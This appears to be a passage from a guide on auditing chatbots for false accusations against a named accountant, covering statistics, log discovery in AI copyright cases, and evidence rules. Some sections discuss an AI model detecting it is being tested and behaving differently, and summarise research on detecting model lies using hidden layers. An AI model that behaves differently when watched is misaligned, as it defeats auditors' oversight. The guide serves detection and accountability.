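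This result applies to the 20 wordings tested. The evidence that the claim has become rarer across all the questions clients might ask is weaker, because the whole fall came from five wordings. If each of the five had been equally likely to rise or fall, all five would have moved in the same direction about 6% of the time. Testing more wordings would resolve this uncertainty better than running the same ones more times. If the chatbot searches the web, the auditor should also spread both rounds over several days, since otherwise an ordinary difference between two days could look like a correction.

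Even a real fall in false claims about the accountant does not prove that the provider acted on the letter. The provider may have released a new model that makes fewer false claims about everybody. To tell which happened, the auditor needs a comparison group of people who had not complained but about whom the chatbot also made false claims. If false claims about them also fell by two thirds, a general update is the likely cause. If there was little change for them, the provider probably did something specific to the accountant's name.

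With 19 comparison people, the auditor can test the letter's effect by checking whether the accountant's rate fell the most. If the letter had no effect, each of the 20 people is equally likely to show the largest fall, so the accountant would do so only 5% of the time. The auditor should choose the comparison people from a pilot and then measure their starting rates again. Otherwise, people chosen for unusually bad pilot results would tend to improve anyway, which could make a targeted correction look like a general one.

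The auditor should also check whether accurate answers have replaced the false ones or the chatbot now refuses to discuss the accountant at all.

The six answers dated after the letter show that the claim persists, whatever the p-value. The fall is still relevant to whether the provider took reasonable steps, and a targeted correction is better evidence of reasonable steps than an update the provider had already planned.

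### Findings about a withdrawn version

Providers replace models faster than courts decide cases. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90 days. A provider may therefore argue that an audit of an old version no longer matters.

The argument is weak when the dispute concerns harm that has already happened. If a client left the accountant in March because of a false answer, the relevant rate of false answers is the one in March, even if a new model was released in June. A regulator investigating whether a provider had tested its product adequately would also need to know how the released version behaved.

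The objection that the model has changed since the audit is stronger when the accountant wants a court to order the provider to stop the model from repeating a false claim. The court then needs to know whether the current product still makes the claim, and the old audit cannot establish that. But the new model may make the same error, because it may have learned from the same text or may retrieve the same page. The direct way to find out is to run the audit's prompts on the new version with the same wording.

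A withdrawn version sometimes remains available elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. An auditor could have collected more answers during those 143 days, but they would have been weaker evidence than answers from the original product, since a different host may use different filters or numerical precision. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints and found that 11 did not match the published model.

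## Evidence that only the provider holds

Some facts that would help the accountant are about the provider's internal decisions or other people's conversations with the chatbot. The accountant can't learn them by asking the chatbot more questions, but the provider may have a record of them.

| What outside queries can't reveal | A record that could |
|---|---|
| How many real users received the fraud claim | Conversation logs, with dates and a count of separate accounts |
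| Which version answered a client in March | The routing record for that conversation |
| Which web pages the model received | The retrieval log |
| Whether a filter applies to the accountant's name | The list of filtered names, with dates, and a log of blocked answers |
| What the company knew, and when | Complaints, support tickets, internal tests and staff messages about them |

The logs would also replace the assumption that 2,000 people a year ask about the accountant with a real count.

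### How large a log sample has to be

Companies store more chatbot conversations than anyone could read, so lawyers usually ask for a random sample. Two US copyright cases established this practice. In the first, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because its chatbot Claude reproduced song lyrics. The publishers wanted to know how often Claude did this for ordinary users.

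The size of the sample depends on how rare the relevant records are and how precise the estimate has to be:

n = z² (1 − p) / (p × e²)

Here p is the share of records expected to be relevant, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and e is the margin of error as a fraction of p. The parties agreed to assume that 0.006% of the records were relevant, but Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) shows that they disagreed about the margin of error.

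| | Margin of error | Records | Relevant records expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 25% | 1 million | 60 |
| The judge's order | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
| The publishers' proposal | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 |

If 60 records in a million were relevant, a 25% margin of error would put the true share between 0.0045% and 0.0075%. The publishers argued that this was too imprecise and that a small sample would miss rare events, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to look for the publishers' lyrics. That example is a poor argument for a larger sample, because one finds a particular conversation by searching for it. Anthropic replied that the publishers had claimed Claude reproduced lyrics on a massive scale but were now treating requests for lyrics as extraordinarily rare.

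Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California settled the dispute in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). Experts for both sides had accepted that any margin of error from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid, and she chose one near 10%, the strict end. By then, Anthropic's expert had lost some credibility because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format her citations, and Claude had invented a title and authors for one of them.

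The judge also required half of the records to come from 22 September to 18 October 2023, just before the lawsuit, and half from the following five months. Anthropic had wanted every record to have the same chance of selection. Equal halves make it easier to compare the two periods, but they give the first 27 days as much weight as the next 156. Anyone who wants a single rate for the whole period has to weight each half by the total number of records from its period, just as the accountant's auditor has to weight neutral and leading questions.

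Anthropic also warned that the publishers' investigators had been testing Claude around the time of the lawsuit, so their prompts could be mistaken for ordinary users' prompts in the logs. The judge later ordered the publishers to disclose how many of one set of 15,000 prompts and answers were theirs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025). The accountant's auditor would cause the same problem. If the logs contain 60 false answers to real users and 18 to the auditor, a count that doesn't separate them would give 78 false answers to real users. The auditor should give whoever does the count a list of the accounts and times to exclude.

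### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The second case is the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, which a court in New York is handling together with similar claims by other publishers and authors. In May 2024 the news organisations asked for chat logs related to their articles. OpenAI (2025) said in a memorandum of 24 November that it compresses old conversations, leaving only a few details, such as the date, searchable. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions the Times.

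The parties therefore negotiated a sample. The news organisations first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million, while OpenAI offered 20 million. The news organisations accepted OpenAI's figure and picked the conversations from a list of metadata that OpenAI provided. The sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and accounts on the Enterprise plan, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

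The parties next disputed how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. The plaintiffs estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million, involved their articles. In a second memorandum, filed on 10 December, OpenAI (2025) proposed to find those conversations with search terms and by matching sequences of words, and to describe the rest with automatic classifiers. OpenAI had removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers from the sample, but not private content such as medical details, finances or trading strategies. The users were not parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chat logs.

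Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had already ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She wrote in her *Order* of 7 November 2025 that OpenAI had not explained why it was not enough to remove identifying details and use a protective order, which restricts who may see the material. She also cited the Concord sample, although OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered to produce all of it. She thought the unrelated conversations mattered too, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that she counted the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million as a third safeguard. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

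In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as "recently discovered". The accountant should likewise ask for logs from before any filter on the accountant's name, because later logs would make the problem look smaller than it was.

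The news organisations no longer accept OpenAI's account of how hard its logs are to search. On 9 July 2026 they asked the court to sanction the company for deleting conversations and for concealing over two years that it had tools to search the content of ChatGPT's answers (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). If they are right about the search tools, a provider's claim that it cannot search for one person's name deserves more scrutiny.

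### One accountant in 20 billion conversations

A sample of this kind works for the news organisations because they are looking for any of 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). It is less likely to work for the accountant, who is looking for one name.

Suppose the provider holds 20 billion conversations from two years, and 4,000 of them are about the accountant. That is one in five million, or 300 times rarer than the records in the Concord case. If 3% of the 4,000 contain the fraud claim, a random sample would be expected to yield this:

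| Conversations in the sample | About the accountant | With the fraud claim | Chance of at least one with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 20 million | 4 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 120 million | 24 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 1.4 billion | 280 | 8.4 | almost 100% |

A provider could truthfully report that it had checked 20 million conversations and found no false statement about the accountant, even though 120 people had received one. Reviewers would need 1.5 billion records just to estimate the number of conversations about the accountant as precisely as the Concord sample measures lyrics.

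### Searching for a name

The accountant therefore needs the targeted search that OpenAI proposed and Wang rejected. The objection to it in the copyright case does not apply here, because conversations about unrelated topics, such as recipes, are not evidence about the accountant's reputation.

OpenAI normally removes names before it analyses any content, so a search for the accountant in a finished sample might find nothing. The provider, or a neutral expert working on its systems, therefore has to search the original logs before the names are removed.

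Searching a provider's stored conversations for a person's name produces a biased sample. The search misses misspelled names, chats that users have deleted, and questions such as "Is the accountant in this letter honest?", where the name is in an attached file. It also returns conversations about other people with the same name.

The choice of search terms can make the result meaningless. If the provider searches for the name together with "fraud" and finds 80 conversations, 60 of them with the false claim, the model's rate of making the claim is not 75%, because the search excluded nearly all the answers without it. The provider should search for the name alone, preferably in the users' questions, and count the answers with and without the claim.

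The auditor can use its own runs to help test the search. If the auditor made 600 runs in the app and the search finds only 540, the search has missed 10% of them. It probably misses a larger share of conversations with real clients, who spell less carefully than a script.

Privacy is also a bigger problem for a name search than for a random sample. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one woman from what she had typed. The accountant could identify people more easily, because those asking are mostly clients, relatives, colleagues and rivals. A conversation that mentions a divorce and a bakery could identify a client, and the accountant would learn that this client had doubts.

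For most purposes, the accountant doesn't need to read the conversations. A neutral expert could report how many users asked about the accountant, how many received the claim and on which dates, and could quote only the sentences that contain it. If the accountant has to prove that a particular client read the claim, that client can agree to release the conversation.

### What deeper access would add

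Logs record the system's outputs to users. An auditor may also ask to see inside the model, and simulations by Goyal and colleagues in November 2026 help in judging when that access is worth pressing for. In each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job and jointly varied its access to the model, its number of queries and its size, which stood for computing power. Access ranged from the model's output alone, through its scores, to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation.

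The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large network, increasing the number of queries from four to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. More computing power reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3.

In the second task, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The researchers measured how often the auditor's network gave a manipulated response a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Guessing would give 50%, and the network stayed at about that level when it had only the output, regardless of the number of queries or the amount of computing power. Access to the model's raw score added 8 percentage points, the last hidden layer 6 and the first hidden layer 5. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

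Those two tasks used small classifiers, but the third used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditor had to recognise when a model's reply was a lie. Its network scored 90% with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 92% with 100 transcripts and 98% with 3,000. But even with full access, it averaged 67% on kinds of lie it had not seen in training. A lie here meant a reply that contradicted an answer the model otherwise gave, so a chatbot that consistently associates the accountant with fraud would not count as lying.

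For the accountant, more queries and a targeted log search are therefore probably more useful than access to the model's internals. That access would matter more if the auditor suspected the provider of tampering with the answers.

### If the provider recognises the auditor

A provider could treat an auditor differently from other users without falsifying anything. It could recognise the auditor's account, payment card or network address, or notice 600 questions about one accountant, and send the auditor's questions to a more cautious version of the model. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. A model may also detect a test and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

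The simplest protection is not to announce the test. The auditor can also have people with no connection to the audit ask some of the questions from their own accounts, at an ordinary pace, on the same days as the main runs. Suppose the fraud claim appears in one of 300 answers to the auditor's account and 12 of 300 answers to the independent accounts. If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It would show that the accounts received different treatment, but the auditor would need the provider's routing records to tell whether the provider had singled out the audit or was running an experiment on some users.

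A provider may also correct only the cases it knows about. To detect this, an auditor who has found that a model makes false claims about 40 people can pick 20 of them at random, report those to the provider and keep the other 20 secret. If false claims then become rarer only for the reported people, the provider has probably blocked individual names or corrected the claims about them. Because the 20 were picked at random, the provider can't argue that the reported cases were easier to fix.

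The drawback is that the chatbot goes on making false statements about the 20 people the auditor hasn't reported. The auditor should get their consent first and report them too after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. For serious accusations, such as murder, it is better to report everyone at once and use invented names for the comparison.

### Access through courts and regulators

A lawsuit is the most direct way to get internal records. Once a US case reaches discovery, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute, which is why the decision to let Robby Starbuck's case proceed matters. Courts in many other countries order much less disclosure and may require a claimant to identify the documents fairly precisely.

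Claimants can also be ordered to disclose their tests. In May 2025 van Keulen refused to make the publishers hand over the prompts that had failed to produce lyrics, because those prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking. By December the publishers had made their later investigation part of their case, and she ordered them to produce all of its prompts and answers, "negative as well as positive" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Split decision*, 2025). An auditor who works for a claimant should therefore assume that the provider will eventually see every run.

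Regulators can demand records without a lawsuit. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data-protection authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs and can obtain access to personal data and premises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can require companies to file special reports, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots. The accountant can also use Article 15 of the GDPR to request a copy of the data the provider holds about the accountant, though the provider may withhold parts of other users' conversations to protect those users' rights.

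Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests. A university team studying false accusations in search summaries might qualify, but an expert hired for the accountant's lawsuit would not. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

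The Act's duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Bing have been on the list since 2023, so the AI answers built into them should be covered. X is also on the list, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed the chatbot Grok. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, but that number alone does not trigger the duty. Researchers should check the Commission's current list before they apply.

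### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began giving a few outside organisations much deeper access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff at METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post from mid-November, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

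Such assessors could check things that no outsider can, such as whether a provider keeps a list of filtered names. But a private person has no right to ask them questions, and one accountant's complaint is unlikely to fall within the agreed scope. Even inside access can be limited. Goyal and colleagues point out that in METR's earlier investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, the three researchers could not query the main model involved.

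Providers have reasonable grounds for some of these limits. Access to a model can help competitors copy it or attackers find ways around its safeguards. Van Keulen accepted that detailed figures on Claude's use were commercially sensitive and let Anthropic restrict them to the other side's lawyers. A published list of filtered names would reveal who had complained, often about an accusation they wanted to suppress. These are good reasons to limit who sees the records and what they can publish, but much weaker grounds for refusing to disclose how many people received a false accusation.

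### Terms that forbid automated testing

Auditors without internal access may still need the provider's permission. OpenAI's consumer terms have long prohibited extracting answers automatically, and Anthropic's have prohibited using its app through a script unless the company allows it. Both companies sell API access for automated use, so these terms mainly restrict audits of the consumer apps.

In the United States, breaking such terms is probably not a crime in itself. Christian Sandvig and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the main computer-crime law. A provider can still close the auditor's accounts during an audit or sue for breach of contract. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which AI companies would promise not to suspend or sue researchers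 who test their systems in good faith.

Without such a promise, an auditor can ask for written permission, but asking gives the provider advance notice of the test. The auditor could instead have people type the questions by hand. If ten people each submit 20 questions a day, 600 runs take three days.

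## Records and reports that can stand as evidence

Suppose ten people have typed the accountant's 600 questions by hand and found the fraud claim in 18 answers. The provider's lawyers will ask whether those 18 answers are genuine and whether the auditor threw away answers without the claim, which would have lowered the rate. Nobody can collect the same answers again, so the auditor needs records made during each run.

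### What to save with each answer

Each run gets its own record. One of the accountant's might look like this:

| Item | Entry for run 214 |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Wording 8, exactly as typed, in a new chat with no earlier messages |
| Raw output | The complete answer with its links and warnings, before anyone tidied it |
| Time | Sent at 14:03:22 UTC on 12 November 2026; answer complete 19 seconds later |
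| Product | Web app, free plan, with the model name on the screen |
| Account | Test account 3, memory off, no custom instructions |
| Settings | English, default reasoning mode |
| Location | Leeds, on an ordinary home connection |
| Tools | Web search ran; the app displayed two search queries |
| Cited pages | Copies of all four, saved within the hour |
| Errors or refusals | None |
| Purpose | Main run |

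Every record should include the model's name because the model can change within a conversation. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a test of four chatbots by Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) at McGill University, ChatGPT occasionally started a conversation on its flagship model, GPT-5.5, and switched to the smaller GPT-5.3-mini partway through.

Auditors need to record errors as carefully as answers. Scripts often resend a question automatically after an error, and if a script keeps only the next successful reply, the auditor loses the evidence of any filter that caused the error, such as the one on Brian Hood's name. Some products also display part of an answer and then withdraw it, which a screen recording will show but a copy of the final page won't.

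The last row follows NAAIMES's advice to tag every log so that readers can tell a debugging run from a final one. Without the tag, the provider could find 40 stray answers in the auditor's files and accuse the auditor of hiding them. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to keep the grading model's logs and the exact version of their code.

### What screenshots, hashes and timestamps prove

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
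|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | This text was on a screen | Whether someone edited the page first, and what came earlier in the chat |
| Screen recording | This answer followed this question in this app | What the account's memory contained, unless the recording shows it |
| Network capture | What the browser sent and received, including details the screen doesn't show | Whether the auditor edited the file afterwards |
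| Cryptographic hash | The file hasn't changed since the auditor calculated the hash | Whether the file was genuine before that, and whether the answer was typical |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | How much older it is, and whether its contents are genuine |

Screenshots are easy to fake because every major browser has developer tools that let a user change the text of a displayed page. Someone could change "has no criminal record" to "has a criminal record" in seconds, and the screenshot would show no sign of the edit. A screen recording is harder to fake, especially if the auditor opens the settings and reloads the page while recording. Reloading fetches the saved conversation from the provider again, which removes a simple edit.

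A network capture is a log of the traffic between the browser and the provider's servers. The connection's encryption doesn't prove who wrote the messages, because the browser and the server share the same keys, so the auditor could have produced either side's messages. The capture is most useful for the conversation's identifier, which the provider can look up in its own logs. Captures may contain login credentials, which the auditor should remove from any copy shared with others.

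A cryptographic hash is a type of checksum, like the codes the auditor records for cited pages. SHA-256, a common formula, always gives 64 characters. If an auditor hashes a forged screenshot, the hash proves only that nobody has altered the forgery since. To date a file, the auditor sends only the file's hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs both.

Hashes can also expose missing runs if the auditor links them in a chain. Each run's hash then covers its own record and the previous hash:

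hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Deleting run 214 would change every hash after it. If the auditor gets a timestamp for the latest hash each evening, nobody can remove an answer later without leaving a mismatch.

An auditor could run the whole test five times and publish only the worst result, and the chain would not reveal the other four audits. Every published file would still pass every check. If the true rate were 1% and the runs were independent, the worst of five audits with 600 runs each would show a rate of about 1.5% on average. The provider's logs could expose the unpublished audits if the auditor had to list all the test accounts in advance.

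The best support for a screenshot comes from a source the auditor doesn't control. Many chatbots let a user create a public link that shows the conversation on the provider's own website. A second person can open the link and record the page independently. They should do so quickly, because the provider or the user can delete the page.

### What belongs in the report

Evaluation reports often omit the information a sceptical reader most needs, such as how the auditors were chosen and paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems for disclosure, from 0 (no information) to 2 (full information). The reports averaged 1.15 for their procedures, 0.35 for the auditor's access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 gave no information on the auditors' selection and pay, including all seven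 by Apollo Research, METR and government AI institutes. The scores measure only disclosure, so a poor evaluation could score well if its report described its faults openly.

A report on the accountant's audit should contain:

- the target quantity and the question population, including the product, language and dates;
- the plan, with proof of when the auditor wrote it;
- every attempt, including clean answers, errors and pilot runs;
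- the grading rules, and how often the graders agreed;
- the confidence interval and the method behind it;
- every departure from the plan, and whether the auditor had seen any results before deciding on it;
- who paid, who chose the auditor, and any other interest in the outcome;
- the raw data and code, or the reason for withholding them and the name of someone who may inspect them.

Staufer and colleagues would also list what would make the findings out of date. For the accountant, this might be a new model or the removal of the blog post that made the accusation.

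Preregistration means fixing the audit plan in advance. The plan should cover the prompt wordings and their weights, the number of runs, the stopping rule, the rule for coding responses and the reasons for discarding a run. The auditor can have the plan timestamped but keep its text private until the audit ends, so that the provider gets no warning.

An auditor who uses pilot answers to choose or improve the questions needs to leave those answers out of the final rate. NAAIMES calls mixing pilot and final answers one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in tests of what models can do. The mistake is just as damaging in an audit of claims about people if the auditor keeps only the wordings that produced the fraud claim in the pilot.

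### Standards that auditors can borrow from

No published standard covers an outside audit of false statements about people. The auditor has to combine several documents with other purposes.

*Audit Cards* is the closest guide to writing the report, but it is a researchers' proposal and leaves the details of each kind of test to other literature. NAAIMES has the most practical advice on logs. In the United States, NIST's January 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations is voluntary and meant for technical staff who run automated tests. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Following either draft would help an auditor show that the work was orderly, but neither sets a standard for whether a court should admit the result.

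The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's 2024 rules for these audits require auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance" and explain their samples, tests and thresholds. The audits check whether a company meets its legal duties, and the auditors work under contract with access to the company's staff and records. An auditor without such a contract can't match that access but can still follow the rules' requirement to state what they were unable to examine and why.

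The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN's human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley first released in 2020, is the best model for preserving web material. Investigators use it when gathering online evidence of war crimes and human rights violations. Under the protocol, they save a page's address, source code, full appearance, embedded files and context, record who collected it, when and from what machine, and then hash the result. They usually collect videos or posts that already exist, but an auditor's question helps create the answer, so the auditor also needs to record the account's state and the runs that produced nothing.

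### Authentication in US courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires a party to show that an item is what the party says it is. The standard is low because the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the item genuine. A client who typed a question into a language model can usually meet it by testifying that the screenshot shows the model's answer.

Another route, Rule 901(b)(9), covers a process or system that "produces an accurate result". The accountant can use this rule while claiming that the chatbot's answer was inaccurate, because the system being relied on is the recording software, which only has to have copied the answer correctly. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule's wording confuses authentication with reliability. It also reports a warning that repealing the rule could cause trouble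 for "simple machine-generated evidence".

Federal Rule of Evidence 902 lets a written certificate from a qualified person replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic files, which experts usually verify by comparing hash values. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that a certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but not reliability.

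A provider can't discredit a screenshot merely by showing that screenshots are easy to forge. The committee cites a 2019 case, *United States v. Peterson*, in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message. Nobody had connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

The committee is also drafting a rule on deepfakes, 901(c), to hold in reserve. A provider that alleged a forgery would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the item was forged, and the accountant would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so the ordinary low standard would still apply if the provider alleged that someone had edited the web page by hand.

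### The expert who presents the rate

A witness who isn't an expert can describe a single answer, but testifying to the 3% rate takes an expert, and Rule 702 governs what that expert may tell the jury. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Federal courts often judge the methods by the factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision.

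| *Daubert* factor | How the accountant's audit might fare |
|---|---|
| Others can test the method | Well, if the auditor publishes the questions and code |
| Peer review | Well for the statistics; an outside statistician should review the audit itself |
| Known error rate | Well, if the report gives the interval and the graders' error rates |
| Standards that control the work | Moderately; the plan and coding rule help, but no official standard exists |
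| General acceptance | Well for the statistics, less well for estimating what people ask chatbots |

The judge also considers whether the method fits the dispute. A careful audit of the API may fail this test if the client used the app. The other side is also likely to challenge the weights for neutral and leading questions, since the accountant's rate was 3% with one mix and about 1% with another. An expert who reports both rates gives them less to challenge.

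State courts can apply different standards. Wolf River Electric's case against Google is in Minnesota, where judges ask whether experts generally accept a new scientific technique and whether the particular test was reliable. It may be hard to show that experts generally accept a way of auditing chatbots that is only a few years old.

### Whether proposed Rule 707 would cover a chatbot's answer

Rule 702 covers witnesses, so it may not apply when a party presents a machine's conclusion without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. According to Bellin, no evidence rule directly prevents this.

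The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the machine's output. The May 2026 version covers a "product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert, but only if it "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness".

The fraud claim meets the first condition because a chatbot wrote it, but it almost certainly doesn't meet the second. If a rival had told clients that the accountant was a convicted fraudster, the accountant could prove the rival said it without qualifying the rival as an expert, because the statement itself is the wrong the accountant complains of. Unlike Bellin's police officer, who wants the jury to believe ChatGPT, the accountant wants the jury to find that the chatbot's claim is false. The hearsay rule restricts out-of-court statements that a party offers as true, so it doesn't keep the chatbot's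 answer out.

Rule 707 would probably apply if the accountant submitted a grading model's marks for all 600 answers without an expert to explain them. The party would then ordinarily need an expert, although in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. If an expert used the grading model and testified about it, Rule 702 would apply directly.

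The rule would also suit a case like Robby Starbuck's, in which the plaintiff wants the court to believe what Google's chatbot said about its own "engineered bias". A human would have to be an expert to give an opinion on why a model favours some people, so under the rule Starbuck would have to show that the chatbot diagnoses its own biases reliably, which nobody has shown. However, his case is in a Delaware state court, which the federal rules don't bind.

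The proposal is still far from becoming law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. During the public comment period, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026, many people objected that the original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. The advisory committee rewrote the rule in May but decided to consult technology experts before publishing it again. In June the committee above it also declined to act, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

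### Free assessment in Europe

Many European courts do not filter expert evidence in this way. A German civil judge freely weighs everything in the case to decide whether a claim is true, and can consider the accountant's audit without first ruling on its method. But German courts usually treat a report that one side commissioned as part of that side's argument, and may appoint their own expert. A sworn written statement can be enough in an application for an urgent injunction, like the one the Munich publishers won against Google.

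Under EU law, courts presume that a "qualified" electronic timestamp, which comes from a supervised provider, shows the correct date and time and that nobody has since changed the data. The other side can still try to prove otherwise. The presumption doesn't cover whether the chatbot produced the recorded answer.

A data-protection authority can start an investigation from a single screenshot, but it has to give reasons for its final decision. The company can challenge those reasons in court, so a gap in the audit that didn't matter when the investigation began may matter a year later.

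### When nobody can repeat the audit exactly

A laboratory can often repeat an experiment on an identical sample, but someone auditing a chatbot can't, because the chatbot draws tokens at random, web pages change and the provider may withdraw the model. Even immediate repeats can give different results. Steel and colleagues ran each of 140 tests three times, and in 27% of the tests the three outcomes were not all the same. In each test, another model tried to get harmful content from a chatbot through conversation. That model wrote new messages each time, so not all of the variation came from the chatbots.

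Another researcher can repeat an audit's procedure but won't necessarily get the same results. When Google released a new Gemini model during the McGill audit, Steel and colleagues ran the same protocol on it. The overall share of successful attacks rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but results on individual topics changed much more. Attacks on one topic went from ten successes in 12 runs to four, while attacks on another went from one success in six runs to six. The topic figures are rough because there were so few runs, but comparing only the overall percentages would have suggested that little had changed.

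Preserving the answers lets the other side check the grading and the arithmetic even after the model is no longer available, but not whether the auditor collected the answers honestly. To check that, two parties can collect answers at the same time, using separate accounts and the same written instructions, without seeing each other's results. One of them could be an expert the provider chooses. Suppose the accountant's auditor finds 18 false answers in 600 and the second party finds 11. If all the runs were independent, two audits of the same system would differ by at least that much about 19% of the time, so the second result doesn't contradict the first.

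The auditor should also write to the provider as soon as collection is finished, before the evidence disappears. Earlier notice could let the provider treat the auditor's accounts differently. The letter should list the conversation identifiers and times and ask the provider to keep those conversations, the routing and retrieval logs and, if possible, a copy of the model. In US federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, and a judge can penalise one that doesn't. Avoiding temporary chats during the audit also helps, because the provider may delete its copies of them within weeks.

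### The auditor's own files

By the end of the audit, the auditor holds false criminal accusations against a named person. If the auditor works in the EU, the GDPR applies to these records, since false information about someone is still personal data. Article 10 allows people to process data about criminal convictions only under official control or where EU or national law permits it. An invented conviction probably counts, so the auditor should identify a legal basis before the first run. Article 9 protects information about health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin, with an exception for legal claims.

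The duties are heavier in a larger audit. The 200 accountants drawn from a professional register haven't asked anyone to investigate them, and the auditor may have to tell them about the data unless an exception applies. One exception covers research where contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. The auditor should store the key separately after replacing the names with random codes rather than hashes, because anyone could hash all 20,000 names on the register in less than a second and look for matches.

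Removing a name from a saved answer changes the file's hash. The auditor should therefore store the original securely and publish a separate redacted copy with its own hash. A lawyer or another trusted person can compare the two and confirm that only the names differ.

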